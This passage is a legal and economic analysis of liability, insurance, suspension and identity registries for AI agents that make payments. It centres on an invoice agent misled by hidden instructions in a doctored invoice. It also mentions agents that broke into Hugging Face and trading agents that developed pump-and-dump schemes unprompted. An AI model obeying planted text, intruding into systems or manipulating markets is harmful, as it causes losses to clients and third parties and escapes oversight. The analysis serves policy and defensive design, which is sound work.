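US consumers have stronger rights than businesses when a thief takes their money. Under Regulation E, a consumer who reports a stolen access device within two business days generally loses no more than $50. However, the regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone without actual authority to make it. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, says that a payment by an agent the consumer had given access to the account may not meet this definition. The consumer could therefore have no right to dispute it.

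For card payments, the networks' private rules matter at least as much as the law. In April 2026, Visa added rules for agents that require identity verification and a token issued for the purpose in place of the card number. According to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, the rules also hold cardholders as responsible for an agent's purchases as for their own. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October rules added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents.

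A cardholder can still dispute a purchase on ordinary grounds, such as goods that never arrived. It is harder to dispute a purchase that went through properly but wasn't what the cardholder wanted. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* notes that Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days, but these don't show how the agent interpreted its instructions.

American Express has announced a more generous policy, which has not started yet. In *The next generation of commerce*, it promises to protect eligible US cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must have registered with the company and sent it a statement of what the cardholder wanted, authenticated by the cardholder. A purchase that deviates from this statement counts as an error. If the statement named the real supplier and the agent paid a fraudster, the cardholder would have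 a good claim. If it only asked for the "best" office chair, the company might refuse the claim because it couldn't verify the mistake. Under this policy, registration gives the victim the operator's name and a right to money, but that right exists only because American Express has agreed to pay.

An agent can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol that lets agents pay websites directly and offers no right to reverse a payment. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but usually only at the request of a court or the police.

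The table applies each rule to a loss of 48,000, in pounds for the British rows.

| How the money was sent | The invoice misled the agent | A thief used a copied key |
|---|---|---|
| US business transfer | The client loses $48,000 | The client probably loses $48,000 if the bank's checks were reasonable |
| US consumer transfer | The consumer probably loses $48,000 | The bank refunds at least $47,950 after a prompt report |
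| UK transfer by an individual or microenterprise | Unsettled: nothing, or at least £47,900 | The bank refunds at least £47,965, unless the customer was grossly careless |
| UK transfer by a larger company | The company probably loses £48,000 | The bank refunds £48,000, unless the contract reduces this |
| Visa card | The cardholder pays, but can dispute goods that never arrived | The cardholder can dispute the payment as fraud |
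| American Express, once the new policy starts | The company refunds $48,000 if the payment deviated from the recorded intent | The cardholder can dispute the payment as fraud |
| Stablecoin through x402 | No right to a refund | No right to a refund |

Victims of key theft are better placed to recover their losses than victims of a doctored invoice, except when the payment is a US business transfer or is made in stablecoins. A client that wants a refund from a British bank may therefore need to establish whether the loss came from a stolen key or a doctored invoice.

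### Claims against people who can't pay

The fraudster owes the client the full $48,000. If there is an illustrative 5% chance of tracing the fraudster, and a 20% chance of collecting the money after that, the claim is worth on average

$$\$48{,}000\times 0.05\times 0.20=\$480$$

A lawyer's fees could use up that amount in an hour or two. Acting within the first day or so is much more promising, because the money may still be in the account that received it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported that in 2023 its recovery team got banks to hold 71% of the money it tried to stop, about $538 million of $758 million. The team mostly takes cases that victims reported quickly, so the client can't expect the same odds a month later.

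The client has a better legal claim against the bookkeeping firm, but suppose the firm has only $15,000. With a 60% chance of winning, the claim is worth at most $9,000 on average, which is less than the $24,000 an expert might charge to replay the payment. If the firm goes bankrupt owing $90,000 to other unsecured creditors, the client would share the $15,000 with them in proportion to what each is owed. The client would get about 11 cents on the dollar, or $5,200, before the costs of the bankruptcy.

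Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is "judgment proof" when they can't fully pay for the harm they cause. This weakens their incentive to take care. It also makes liability insurance look like poor value, because the premium has to cover losses they would never have paid. Even if the bookkeeping firm phones suppliers, its clients still face a 1.92% chance each year of losing $48,000, an expected loss of about $920. If the firm were liable for these losses, a fair premium for full cover would also be about $920. But without insurance the owners can lose only the firm's $15,000, which makes their expected loss $288 a year. Insurance would cost them more than three times that amount, mostly for their clients' benefit.

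Owners who dislike risk might buy the insurance anyway to protect their business. But in Shavell's model, which accounts for dislike of risk, people with few enough assets still won't buy it.

### Insurance and its exclusions

The client's crime insurance could pay the client directly for the loss, and the firm's professional liability insurance would pay if the firm were legally responsible. General liability insurance is unlikely to help because it mainly covers injury and property damage.

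Businesses and insurers have disputed for years whether crime policies cover payments that staff were tricked into making. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company had paid fraudsters who phoned and then emailed with new bank details for a supplier. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer-fraud cover didn't apply, because the email was only incidental to the loss. Two years later, in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, a different appeals court ruled for a manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone posing as its supplier by email. Insurers increasingly sell separate cover for this kind of deception. The standard "fraudulent impersonation" endorsement from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for many American insurers, covers a business that transfers money in good faith on an impostor's instruction.

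It isn't clear that a program can act in good faith or rely on anything, so the insurer could make much the same argument as a British bank. The endorsement also lets the insurer require the business to verify instructions before paying. A firm that never phoned the supplier could then lose its cover for the same reason that a court found it negligent. Even a successful claim may not cover the whole loss. If the client's policy had a $25,000 limit for impersonation, it would still be $23,000 short.

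Exclusions for AI complicate recovery from insurance. The Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would barely affect the $48,000 claim, because general liability policies rarely cover misdirected money anyway. An "absolute" exclusion drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley for professional liability and certain other policies is much more serious. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. A bookkeeping firm with this exclusion would have no cover for agent-0417's mistakes, and perhaps none for those of a human clerk who relied on an AI summary of the invoice.

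Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy, developed by the company Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. It probably wouldn't pay if an agent had obeyed 2% of hidden instructions ever since the firm bought it.

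A law could require operators to carry insurance, as most US states require of drivers. England requires solicitors' firms to carry professional insurance of at least £2 million per claim, and a 2010 Act lets victims claim directly from an insolvent firm's insurer. Compulsory insurance would solve the problem of the firm with $15,000, but the law would have to limit exclusions like Berkley's. It also wouldn't help a client with no legal claim against the operator, because liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable.

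A faulty agent could also harm many clients at once. If the firm's agent paid the same fraudster $48,000 from each of 40 clients' accounts, the losses would total $1.92 million. A policy with a $1 million annual limit would pay each client about $25,000. Insurers could face even larger losses, since thousands of firms may use the same model and the same attack could work against all of them.

### Suspending the agent

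Suspending agent-0417's ID can prevent the next payment if the bank checks whether the ID is still valid, but it doesn't recover the $48,000. Under Article 4A, the client generally can't cancel an order the bank has already accepted unless the bank agrees.

How fast suspension takes effect depends on how often the bank checks the agent's status. If the bank checks the registry for every order, suspension takes effect within seconds. If it accepts access tokens that last an hour, an agent with a new token can keep paying for up to an hour. If it downloads a list of suspended IDs once a day, the delay could be nearly 24 hours and would average about 12. A misled agent might do no further damage during the delay, because the next invoice is probably genuine. But a thief with the key has reason to act quickly, and by sending a $48,000 order every ten minutes could take another $288,000 in an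 hour, if the account held that much and the bank didn't notice.

The firm has several ways to shut things down, and they don't all stop the same things.

| Action | The misled agent's payments | The thief's payments | The agent's emails and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent ID | Stop at banks that check | Stop at banks that check | Continue wherever nobody checks the ID |
| Revoke the delegation record | Stop at banks that check | Stop at banks that check | Continue |
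| Suspend the model vendor account | Stop once the agent needs the model again | Continue | Stop once the agent needs the model again |
| Shut down the firm's machine | Stop | Continue | Stop, unless copies run elsewhere |

The thief's payments continue after the last two actions because the thief uses another computer and never calls the model. A firm that doesn't know what happened should therefore revoke the credentials as well as stop the program. It should also replace the agent's other passwords and API keys, and revoke any keys the agent gave to sub-agents. Otherwise, a bank that checks only a sub-agent's certificate might keep accepting that sub-agent's orders.

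Suspension also leaves the cause in place. The misled agent may have saved the fraudster's account details as the supplier's. If the firm starts agent-0418 with the same supplier list, the new agent could send next month's payment to the fraudster without reading any hidden text. The fraudster can also send the same invoice to other firms, whose agents have their own IDs. A registry cannot suspend an agent that has no public ID, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

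Banks can also hold a suspicious payment and leave the agent running. UK law now lets payment firms delay some payments for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and need time to contact the customer. For the bookkeeping client, a phone call during the delay could save the whole $48,000, while suspending the agent once the payment had gone through would save none of it.

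Suspending an agent by mistake also causes harm. Agent-0417 pays about 20 invoices each working day, so a three-day suspension would delay about 60 payments, some of which would incur late fees. A false complaint could cause the same harm. If the evidence is weak, the bank could limit the agent to accounts it has paid before while someone investigates, which would let most of the 60 payments go out on time.

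## Judging whether identification deters harm

Suspending agent-0417 can't undo a payment, but people who expect their victims to trace them may take more care or decide not to cause harm. Arbel and colleagues give deterrence as one reason why the law needs a way to identify the AIs involved in a harm. However, an ID scheme can deter only people whose own risk it raises, and they aren't always the ones who cause the harm.

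### Who there is to deter

A careless operator doesn't want its agent to hurt anyone, but it skips precautions to save money. It usually does business under its own name and has something to lose. If complaints about its agent are likely to reach it, it has a reason to fix the agent before any arrive.

A malicious operator deploys an agent to cause harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented persona, and another agent that runs many apparently unrelated accounts. Their operators would have good reason to fear a verified ID and would look for ways around it, such as leaving the agent unregistered or registering it through a shell company.

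An attacker has little to fear from somebody else's agent ID, which leads to the operator, as it did after the $48,000 payment.

Identification is unlikely to deter the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues mention trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes (talking up a stock in order to sell it) without anyone asking them to. Making the operator pay doesn't deter the agent. Arbel and colleagues use "thick" identity to mean a durable identifier that accurately reflects an AI's own coherent goals. The law would probably need something like that before it could give an AI incentives of its own, and Agent-0417's ID only identifies a bookkeeping firm.

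### The expected penalty

Since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), economists have modelled deterrence as a comparison between what someone gains from an act and the penalty they can expect. For harm caused through an agent, a simple version of the expected penalty is

$$E = p_t \times p_l \times s \times L$$

where $p_t$ is the chance that someone traces the responsible person, $p_l$ the chance that a court then finds that person liable, $s$ the share of the award that the victim collects, and $L$ the loss.

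The bookkeeping client already knows who its bookkeeper is, so $p_t$ is close to 100% with or without an agent ID. The ID matters much more when the victim doesn't know the operator. Suppose an agent floods a small hotel chain with fake bookings and the chain loses $50,000. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Who is responsible | Traced | Liable | Collected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
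| Careless operator, no ID scheme | 20% | 50% | 80% | $4,000 |
| Careless operator, with an ID scheme | 95% | 50% | 80% | $19,000 |
| Attacker using someone else's agent, with or without a scheme | 5% | 90% | 10% | $225 |
| Careless operator, if using the scheme is a defence | 95% | 10% | 80% | $3,800 |

The scheme adds $15,000 to the careless operator's expected penalty. Whether this changes its behaviour depends on how likely the harm is and what it would cost to prevent. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance each year of doing this much damage, and proper testing would cost $1,200 a year and prevent nine in ten such incidents. Without the scheme, testing saves the operator 0.10 × 0.9 × $4,000 = $360 a year in expected penalties, so a selfish operator won't pay for it. With the scheme, testing saves $1,710 a year, so even a selfish operator should test. Testing is worth its cost in both cases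 because it prevents $4,500 of expected losses a year, but without the scheme most of that benefit goes to strangers.

The attacker's $225 barely changes. Better logs might double the chance of tracing the attacker to 10%, which would raise the expected penalty to $450. A bigger fine won't solve this either. To match the proceeds of a $50,000 theft, the fine would have to be

$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{0.05\times0.90\times0.10}\approx\$11.1\text{ million}$$

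and this assumes that the state could still collect 10% of such a large sum. Prison doesn't depend on what the attacker owns, but somebody has to find the attacker first. The scheme could still reduce attacks indirectly, if it pushed operators to guard their keys and filter hidden text.

A malicious operator who steals $50,000 with its own registered agent might face a 95% chance of being traced, a 90% chance of being held liable if traced, and an 80% collection rate, for an expected penalty of $34,200. The theft would still be profitable if returning the money were the only risk, though the prospect of prison would deter many people. If the same person hijacks another firm's agent instead, the expected penalty drops to $225, so an effective ID scheme gives malicious operators a reason to hijack other firms' agents rather than use their own.

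In the last row of the table, the most worrying for anyone designing a rule, courts accept the ID scheme as enough to show reasonable care. The operator's expected penalty then falls to $3,800, slightly less than with no scheme, and testing is again not worth $1,200. With these figures, the scheme weakens deterrence whenever it lowers the chance of liability below 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.95, or about 10.5%.

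The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, raised a similar question in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposed that phone companies check the companies that send them calls. The FCC asked whether to excuse phone companies from some of these checks when the sender holds a token admitting it to the signed caller ID system. It was concerned that phone companies relying on this exemption would know less about the senders they were supposed to monitor.

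### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of tracing has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on crime suggests that people don't respond this way. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler's review for the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, then speed, then severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin says he now thinks the deterrent is specifically the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of what follows.

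Agent IDs mainly raise the chance of getting caught, but much of the best evidence that this deters crime is about police who are visibly present. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied Buenos Aires after a 1994 bombing, when police began guarding Jewish and Muslim buildings around the clock. Car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75%. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Nagin separates this guarding role from the work of catching offenders afterwards, which agent IDs help with and for which the evidence of deterrence is much weaker.

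A DNA database is a closer comparison because it also helps investigators identify someone after the event. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares similar offenders before and after a large expansion of Denmark's database. Adding offenders to the database reduced reoffending over the next year by up to 42%. The paper estimates that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by more than 2%.

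So identification after the event can deter people, at least when they know about it. But an operator may be able to replace an agent ID, while nobody can replace their DNA. DNA left at a crime scene also usually belongs to someone who was there, whereas the ID of a hijacked agent belongs to a bystander. The Danish result therefore applies more to an established firm than to a fraudster.

Agent identity should also speed up punishment, since a registry lookup takes minutes and tracing the Hugging Face intrusion took days. But punishment is still slow if an operator learns of a complaint today and loses in court three years later.

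Nobody appears to have measured whether IDs make AI agents cause less harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, frameworks for agent identity were still at an early stage and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. A good test would need a platform to introduce IDs for some agents before others and then compare how much harm each group caused. For now, the evidence has to come from other identity schemes.

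### Signed caller ID

The closest large precedent is STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for signing phone calls. The phone company where a call begins signs the caller's number and adds a grade for how much it knows. An A means it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, for instance because the call came from abroad. The signature identifies only the phone company, but investigators can ask that company who its customer was.

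Large phone companies had to start signing calls by the end of June 2021, and the volume of automated calls has hardly changed since. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by the call-blocking company YouMail of roughly 50 to 55 billion calls a year over five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was somewhat lower, at 48.7 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). These totals are a crude measure because they include appointment reminders and other calls people want. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up only about half of the calls in July 2026.

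Complaints fell much more. The US Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) counts 3.4 million robocall complaints in fiscal 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024, but 1.6 million in 2025. Signed caller ID and call blocking may both have contributed to the fall, and some people probably just stopped complaining. The FTC doesn't verify complaints, so the figures can't separate these explanations.

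Researchers who study the phone system are mostly pessimistic. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) concludes that existing defences, including authentication and stricter legal penalties, have "largely failed to deter" phone abuse. According to *Robocalls* (2026), they failed because the authentication system can't fully authenticate calls that start abroad or pass through older equipment, and robocallers adapted to these gaps. Only 4,084 of 9,242 phone companies had completely installed the system by September 2025, according to a finding by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported in The Independent.

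Many signed calls also carry the wrong grade. The FCC cites data showing that 48% of illegal calls have an A. In 2024, the phone company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls with a spoofed number and a fake recording of President Biden's voice. Investigators still identified the political consultant responsible, and the FCC fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Lingo paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. The FCC (2025) said that other robocallers get around the system through internet phone companies with direct access to real numbers, so they have less need to fake one.

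These problems keep $p_t$ low, but the rest of the formula may matter more, because investigators often know where the calls come from. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 90% of problematic calls to 45 phone companies. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, described how investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to a company called SK Teleco and told the companies downstream, which kept carrying its calls.

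The chance that a robocaller pays a fine has been close to zero. By 2019, the FCC had collected about 0.003% of its robocall fines, according to the headline of Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*. At that rate, even a 95% chance of tracing the caller and a 90% chance of liability would produce an expected penalty of about $1.40 for a $50,000 harm. The FTC had collected more, about 8% of $1.5 billion. *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, a critical commentary in the telecoms publication Commsrisk, quotes the FCC's admission that the Justice Department collected nothing in the robocall cases the FCC referred to it between January 2022 and November 2023. Signed caller ID is therefore a weak test of whether identification deters people who would have to pay.

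The comparison applies well to malicious operators, who could route agents through lax registries abroad much as robocallers use lax phone companies. It applies less well to careless operators, because most illegal robocallers break the law knowingly. The phone companies offer better evidence about carelessness. In the first half of 2025, according to data the FCC cites, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers did so for 57%. Perhaps the top-tier carriers were more careful because they had more to lose, although they also have better equipment.

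### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' real names before letting them comment, usually by checking national registration numbers. Commenters could still appear under a nickname, so the system worked rather like a registry that keeps the operator's name private until someone has a legal reason to ask for it. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that lawmakers wanted to curb libel, false rumours and abuse after a series of celebrity suicides.

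A study by the Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% under South Korea's real-name rule, according to a TechCrunch article relayed by Poynter (2012). The article doesn't say whether this was a drop of 0.9 percent or 0.9 percentage points, but the effect was small either way. The rule at first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and later those with more than 100,000. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* says that abusive commenters moved to foreign sites, which were exempt. The names also attracted hackers, who in 2011 stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld.

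The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. The judges found that the rule discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment. The rule may therefore have deterred lawful critics more than abusive commenters. The court reached a similar decision about elections in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

The constitutional objection mostly doesn't apply to agents, except those that publish or campaign, because paying an invoice isn't political speech. The pattern of who responded is more relevant to agents. A small honest firm might give up a useful agent because it fears the legal risk, while a fraudster moves to a service that doesn't require ID. The tiny fall in abuse is harder to apply, because an insulting comment usually causes less provable loss than a $50,000 bill, so its victims have less reason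 to sue and commenters have less reason to worry.

### Remote ID for drones

Many people who fly drones where they shouldn't are careless hobbyists, so drones are a better comparison for careless operators of AI agents. US rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can match the identifier to the owner's registration. The FAA calls the system a "digital license plate", according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Pilots who couldn't comply by the first deadline had until 16 March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

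No published before-and-after count of violations seems to exist, so nobody can say whether Remote ID made pilots fly more carefully. Older figures suggest that pilots had little reason to worry about being fined. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Between October 2022 and June 2024, it proposed fines totalling about $341,000 against 27 drone operators, or roughly one proposed fine for every 80 airport reports. The comparison is loose, because some reports describe legal flights or even birds, and some fines concerned flights elsewhere.

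Remote ID should raise a drone pilot's risk of being caught by showing police where the pilot is. The GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* calls finding the pilot one of the biggest challenges for police who respond to an unauthorised drone. But police may lack the equipment to read the signal, and the tribal, state and local forces the GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID.

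Agent IDs could easily have the same problem. Suppose only one hotel in ten knows how to look up an agent. That hotel has a 95% chance of tracing the operator, while the other nine still have a 20% chance. The average is 27.5%, so a careless operator's expected penalty is $5,500 instead of $19,000. If the operator also thinks nobody looks up IDs, it will behave as if the expected penalty were $4,000.

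### Exclusion, reputation and cheap new identities

Supporters of agent IDs can reply that deterrence doesn't need courts or fines. If an agent causes trouble, every bank and website that reads its ID can turn it away. The FCC says that signed caller ID was supposed to work partly like this. Phone companies would earn reputations from the calls they signed, and others would treat their calls accordingly.

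Exclusion worked in one large robocall case. In July 2022, the FCC ordered US phone companies to stop carrying calls from eight providers linked to an operation that sold car warranties. The FCC later said that such calls had fallen by 99%. It also fined the operation nearly $300 million, but long after the calls had dropped. According to Commsrisk, the people behind the operation had faced prosecution for similar conduct about ten years earlier, which evidently hadn't deterred them.

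Exclusion loses its force if the excluded operator can come back under a new name. Let $G$ be what an operator gains by cheating, $F$ the cost of a new identity, and $D$ the profit it gives up while it builds a new reputation. If cheating always leads to exclusion and nothing else, it pays whenever

$$G > F + D$$

According to the STI-GA (2026), which governs the US signing system, the smallest phone companies in the system pay $450 a year. If an agent registry charged a similar fee and treated newcomers like everyone else, $D$ would be close to zero, and cheating would be profitable whenever it brought in more than about $450.

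The STI-GA's experience suggests that it isn't very hard for a removed company to come back. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 companies from a database that a company must be in to sign calls. The STI-GA and its administrator found only 52 possible matches among the companies authorised to sign, and had revoked the tokens of seven by the end of 2025. Some companies had another entry under an affiliate's or owner's name, and others quickly refiled correctly. Not all of them were evading removal, since mergers are common in the industry and some companies had only let their paperwork lapse. The STI-GA had to go slowly because it couldn't easily tell which companies were evading removal. Over 550 new companies joined in 2025.

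The FCC complains that the STI-GA has permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The FCC has proposed stricter vetting, partly to stop companies from returning under new names.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model people who meet at random, choose whether to cooperate, and can escape a bad record by returning as newcomers under new names. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a good record, because then nobody gains by starting again. They prove that when people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

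For agents, the dues might be a low payment limit. Suppose an established agent earns its operator $3,000 a month, while a new one earns $500 a month during a six-month restriction. Then $D$ is 6 × $2,500 = $15,000. With a $450 fee, cheating doesn't pay unless it brings in more than $15,450. To deter a $50,000 theft, the restriction would have to last about 20 months. Every honest newcomer would bear the same cost, which is the "social cost" in the paper's title. A high entry fee would let newcomers earn trust immediately, but it would keep out honest operators who expected to earn little.

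Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that the problem is disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose giving each person exactly one pseudonym, handed out at events that people attend in person, so that a banned user can't open another account. People could then stay anonymous and still have something to lose. A similar limit for agents would have to apply to their operators. Otherwise, if agent-0417 got a bad reputation, the bookkeeping firm could replace it with agent-0418 in a few minutes.

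An established firm already has something to lose. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue that the desire for a good reputation still restrains people online, even though a pseudonym lets them escape some of the disgrace. A bookkeeping firm with 30 clients can't abandon its name without losing them. Being cut off by its bank for even a week might worry the firm more than a lawsuit.

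Publishing records of past conduct can also discourage harmless activity. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) examines a website that began showing each user's past comments. Users then posted fewer malicious comments, but also fewer comments overall. An operator that feared a permanent record of a mistake might likewise turn down useful work that carried some risk of error.

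None of this gives an attacker a reputation to protect, and reputation might even help a fraudster choose a target. If banks check payments from trusted agents less closely, a fraudster gains most by hijacking an agent with years of good conduct, and doesn't have to build trust with a new one.

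## Choosing what an identity rule or registry should require

Requiring more agents to carry IDs won't do much to stop fraudsters from hijacking them, but lawmakers and standards bodies can also attach other requirements to an ID. They could require banks to check the payee, require operators to keep logs long enough to be used in a trial, or refuse to register operators without insurance. Most proposals so far deal mainly with the ID itself.

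### The proposals and their status

Chan and colleagues published an early full scheme for agent IDs in 2024 and recommended only limited experiments with it. The company hosting an agent would issue the ID and link it to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. Police could then trace a sub-agent making scam calls to the agent that launched it. A payment service might limit how often agents without IDs could use it, but shouldn't shut them out.

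The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which nobody enforces, recommends credentials that are narrow, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent. It recommends that cloud platforms tie these credentials to the computers where the agent is meant to run, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. It also recommends that operators have an agent certified again after a significant change to its model.

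In the United States, NIST's draft paper on agent identity consists mostly of questions for industry. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but companies can generally ignore NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires compliance.

Internet standards are at a similar stage. The IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco included a "birds of a feather" session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss a problem before deciding whether to set up a working group. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting, expects that deciding what information to send will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to send it. Hood's identifier scheme is still a draft, which anyone can submit. The Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service is a working project but only weeks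 old.

China has gone furthest. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines propose to "explore" registration platforms that would hold information on an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates. The Singapore document describes this as a call for a centralised platform, which seems too strong. The list leaves out the operator, so if a platform kept to it, the bookkeeping client could find out who had made agent-0417's software, but not who was running it.

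National standards followed in June. The industry ministry's explanation, republished in 中国上海自贸试验区's *AI进入“协同时代”！《人工智能 智能体互联》系列国家标准解读* (2026), describes a registration service that verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and gives it a unique code. The service can later lock or cancel the account. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, cites a state television report of a unified identity framework for all AI agents. But 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the standards are guiding technical documents, which companies don't have to follow.

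Work on the system continues. In July, a senior adviser to the ministry said that identifiers and protocols were not yet unified (祝, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). Later that month, officials allocated the first nodes of the identity-code system. They still had to write standards for auditing agents and for agents' transactions (周, 2026, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*). This order is unfortunate because anyone investigating a misled agent would learn much more from an audit log than from an identity code. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-regulatory pact in which they also promised verification and trust mechanisms (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*).

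Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed registry design from an August workshop. An agent would register with a third party, which would tie it to a responsible person or company and give it a pseudonymous identifier. Anyone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm only that the agent had one, or ask for parts of a profile listing the agent's model, provider, principal and permissions. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive information and release it only through due process after the agent had caused harm. The scheme could start with voluntary adoption of existing and proposed standards, so it wouldn't need a new law.

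### Registering the operator, the software or the instance

The victim most needs the operator's name, so a registry should at least require an entry for the operator. Registering every instance separately would quickly become unmanageable. If agent-0417 handles 20 invoices each working day and starts two sub-agents for each invoice, it creates about 10,000 sub-agents a year. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system should work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but filling in a form for every 20-millisecond agent would be impractical.

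The operator could instead register once and sign certificates for its own agents, which would sign certificates for their sub-agents. The bank would keep these certificates with each order, so the firm couldn't later delete the only record that agent-0417 was its agent. Under the Chinese standards, the registration service assigns each agent's code. This takes more work but lets the service lock one agent without the operator's help. If operators issued the certificates, the registry would need the power to block a single certificate. Otherwise, it could stop a bad agent only by suspending the whole firm.

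Each certificate should also name the software and its version. If the same hidden text works on an agent that 3,000 firms use, the software's maker needs to find all 3,000.

The operator's name may not lead to anyone who can pay. Hadfield and colleagues mention a bill before the Argentine Congress and a proposal in Delaware for companies that AI agents would run. They warn that people could avoid liability by shifting it onto an agent. If lawmakers allow such companies, a registry should record the human or ordinary company that owns each one. Lawmakers would still have to decide when the owner must pay.

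### All agents, or only consequential acts

Hadfield and colleagues cite a report from Cloudflare, a major web infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Checking the legal identity behind all of it would be expensive and mostly pointless. Hadfield and colleagues would set stricter requirements for riskier acts, just as a person needs ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact people. The Chinese guidelines similarly reserve filing, testing and recalls for sensitive sectors, and leave everyday office and entertainment uses mostly to self-assessment and platforms' own rules.

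The duty to check should fall on the bank or phone company. A law that only required agents to register would depend on malicious operators obeying it, whereas regulators already know who the banks are and can inspect them.

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If banks had to check an agent's ID only for payments over $10,000, a thief could avoid the check by sending the $48,000 as five payments of $9,600. To catch this, the bank would have to add up the payments from each account over a day or a week. It would also have to know that an agent was paying, which it can't tell if the firm has given the agent a staff member's login. In the survey figures cited earlier, about a third of organisations let agents borrow staff credentials. If an operator hides its agent behind a human login, the rule could make the operator bear any loss that an ID check would have prevented.

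A rule limited to certain services also misses agents that break in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole credentials, and no service would have had a chance to ask them for an ID first.

### Who may look up the operator

Licence plates are the usual model for a registry that keeps names private, and they show how such a registry can go wrong. In 1989, a man murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. A 1994 federal law restricts access to these records but allows disclosure for purposes such as lawsuits and insurance claims.

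An agent registry could avoid much of this danger by treating businesses and individuals differently. A bookkeeping firm already advertises its name, so the registry could publish it. For a person who uses an agent at home, access could depend on who is asking:

- anybody could check that the ID is in force and send the operator a message through the registry;
- a bank could see the permissions relevant to a payment, without the rest of the profile;
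- a victim with evidence of harm could get the operator's name, after the operator had a chance to object;
- the police would need a court order, and the operator would learn of the search once secrecy was no longer necessary.

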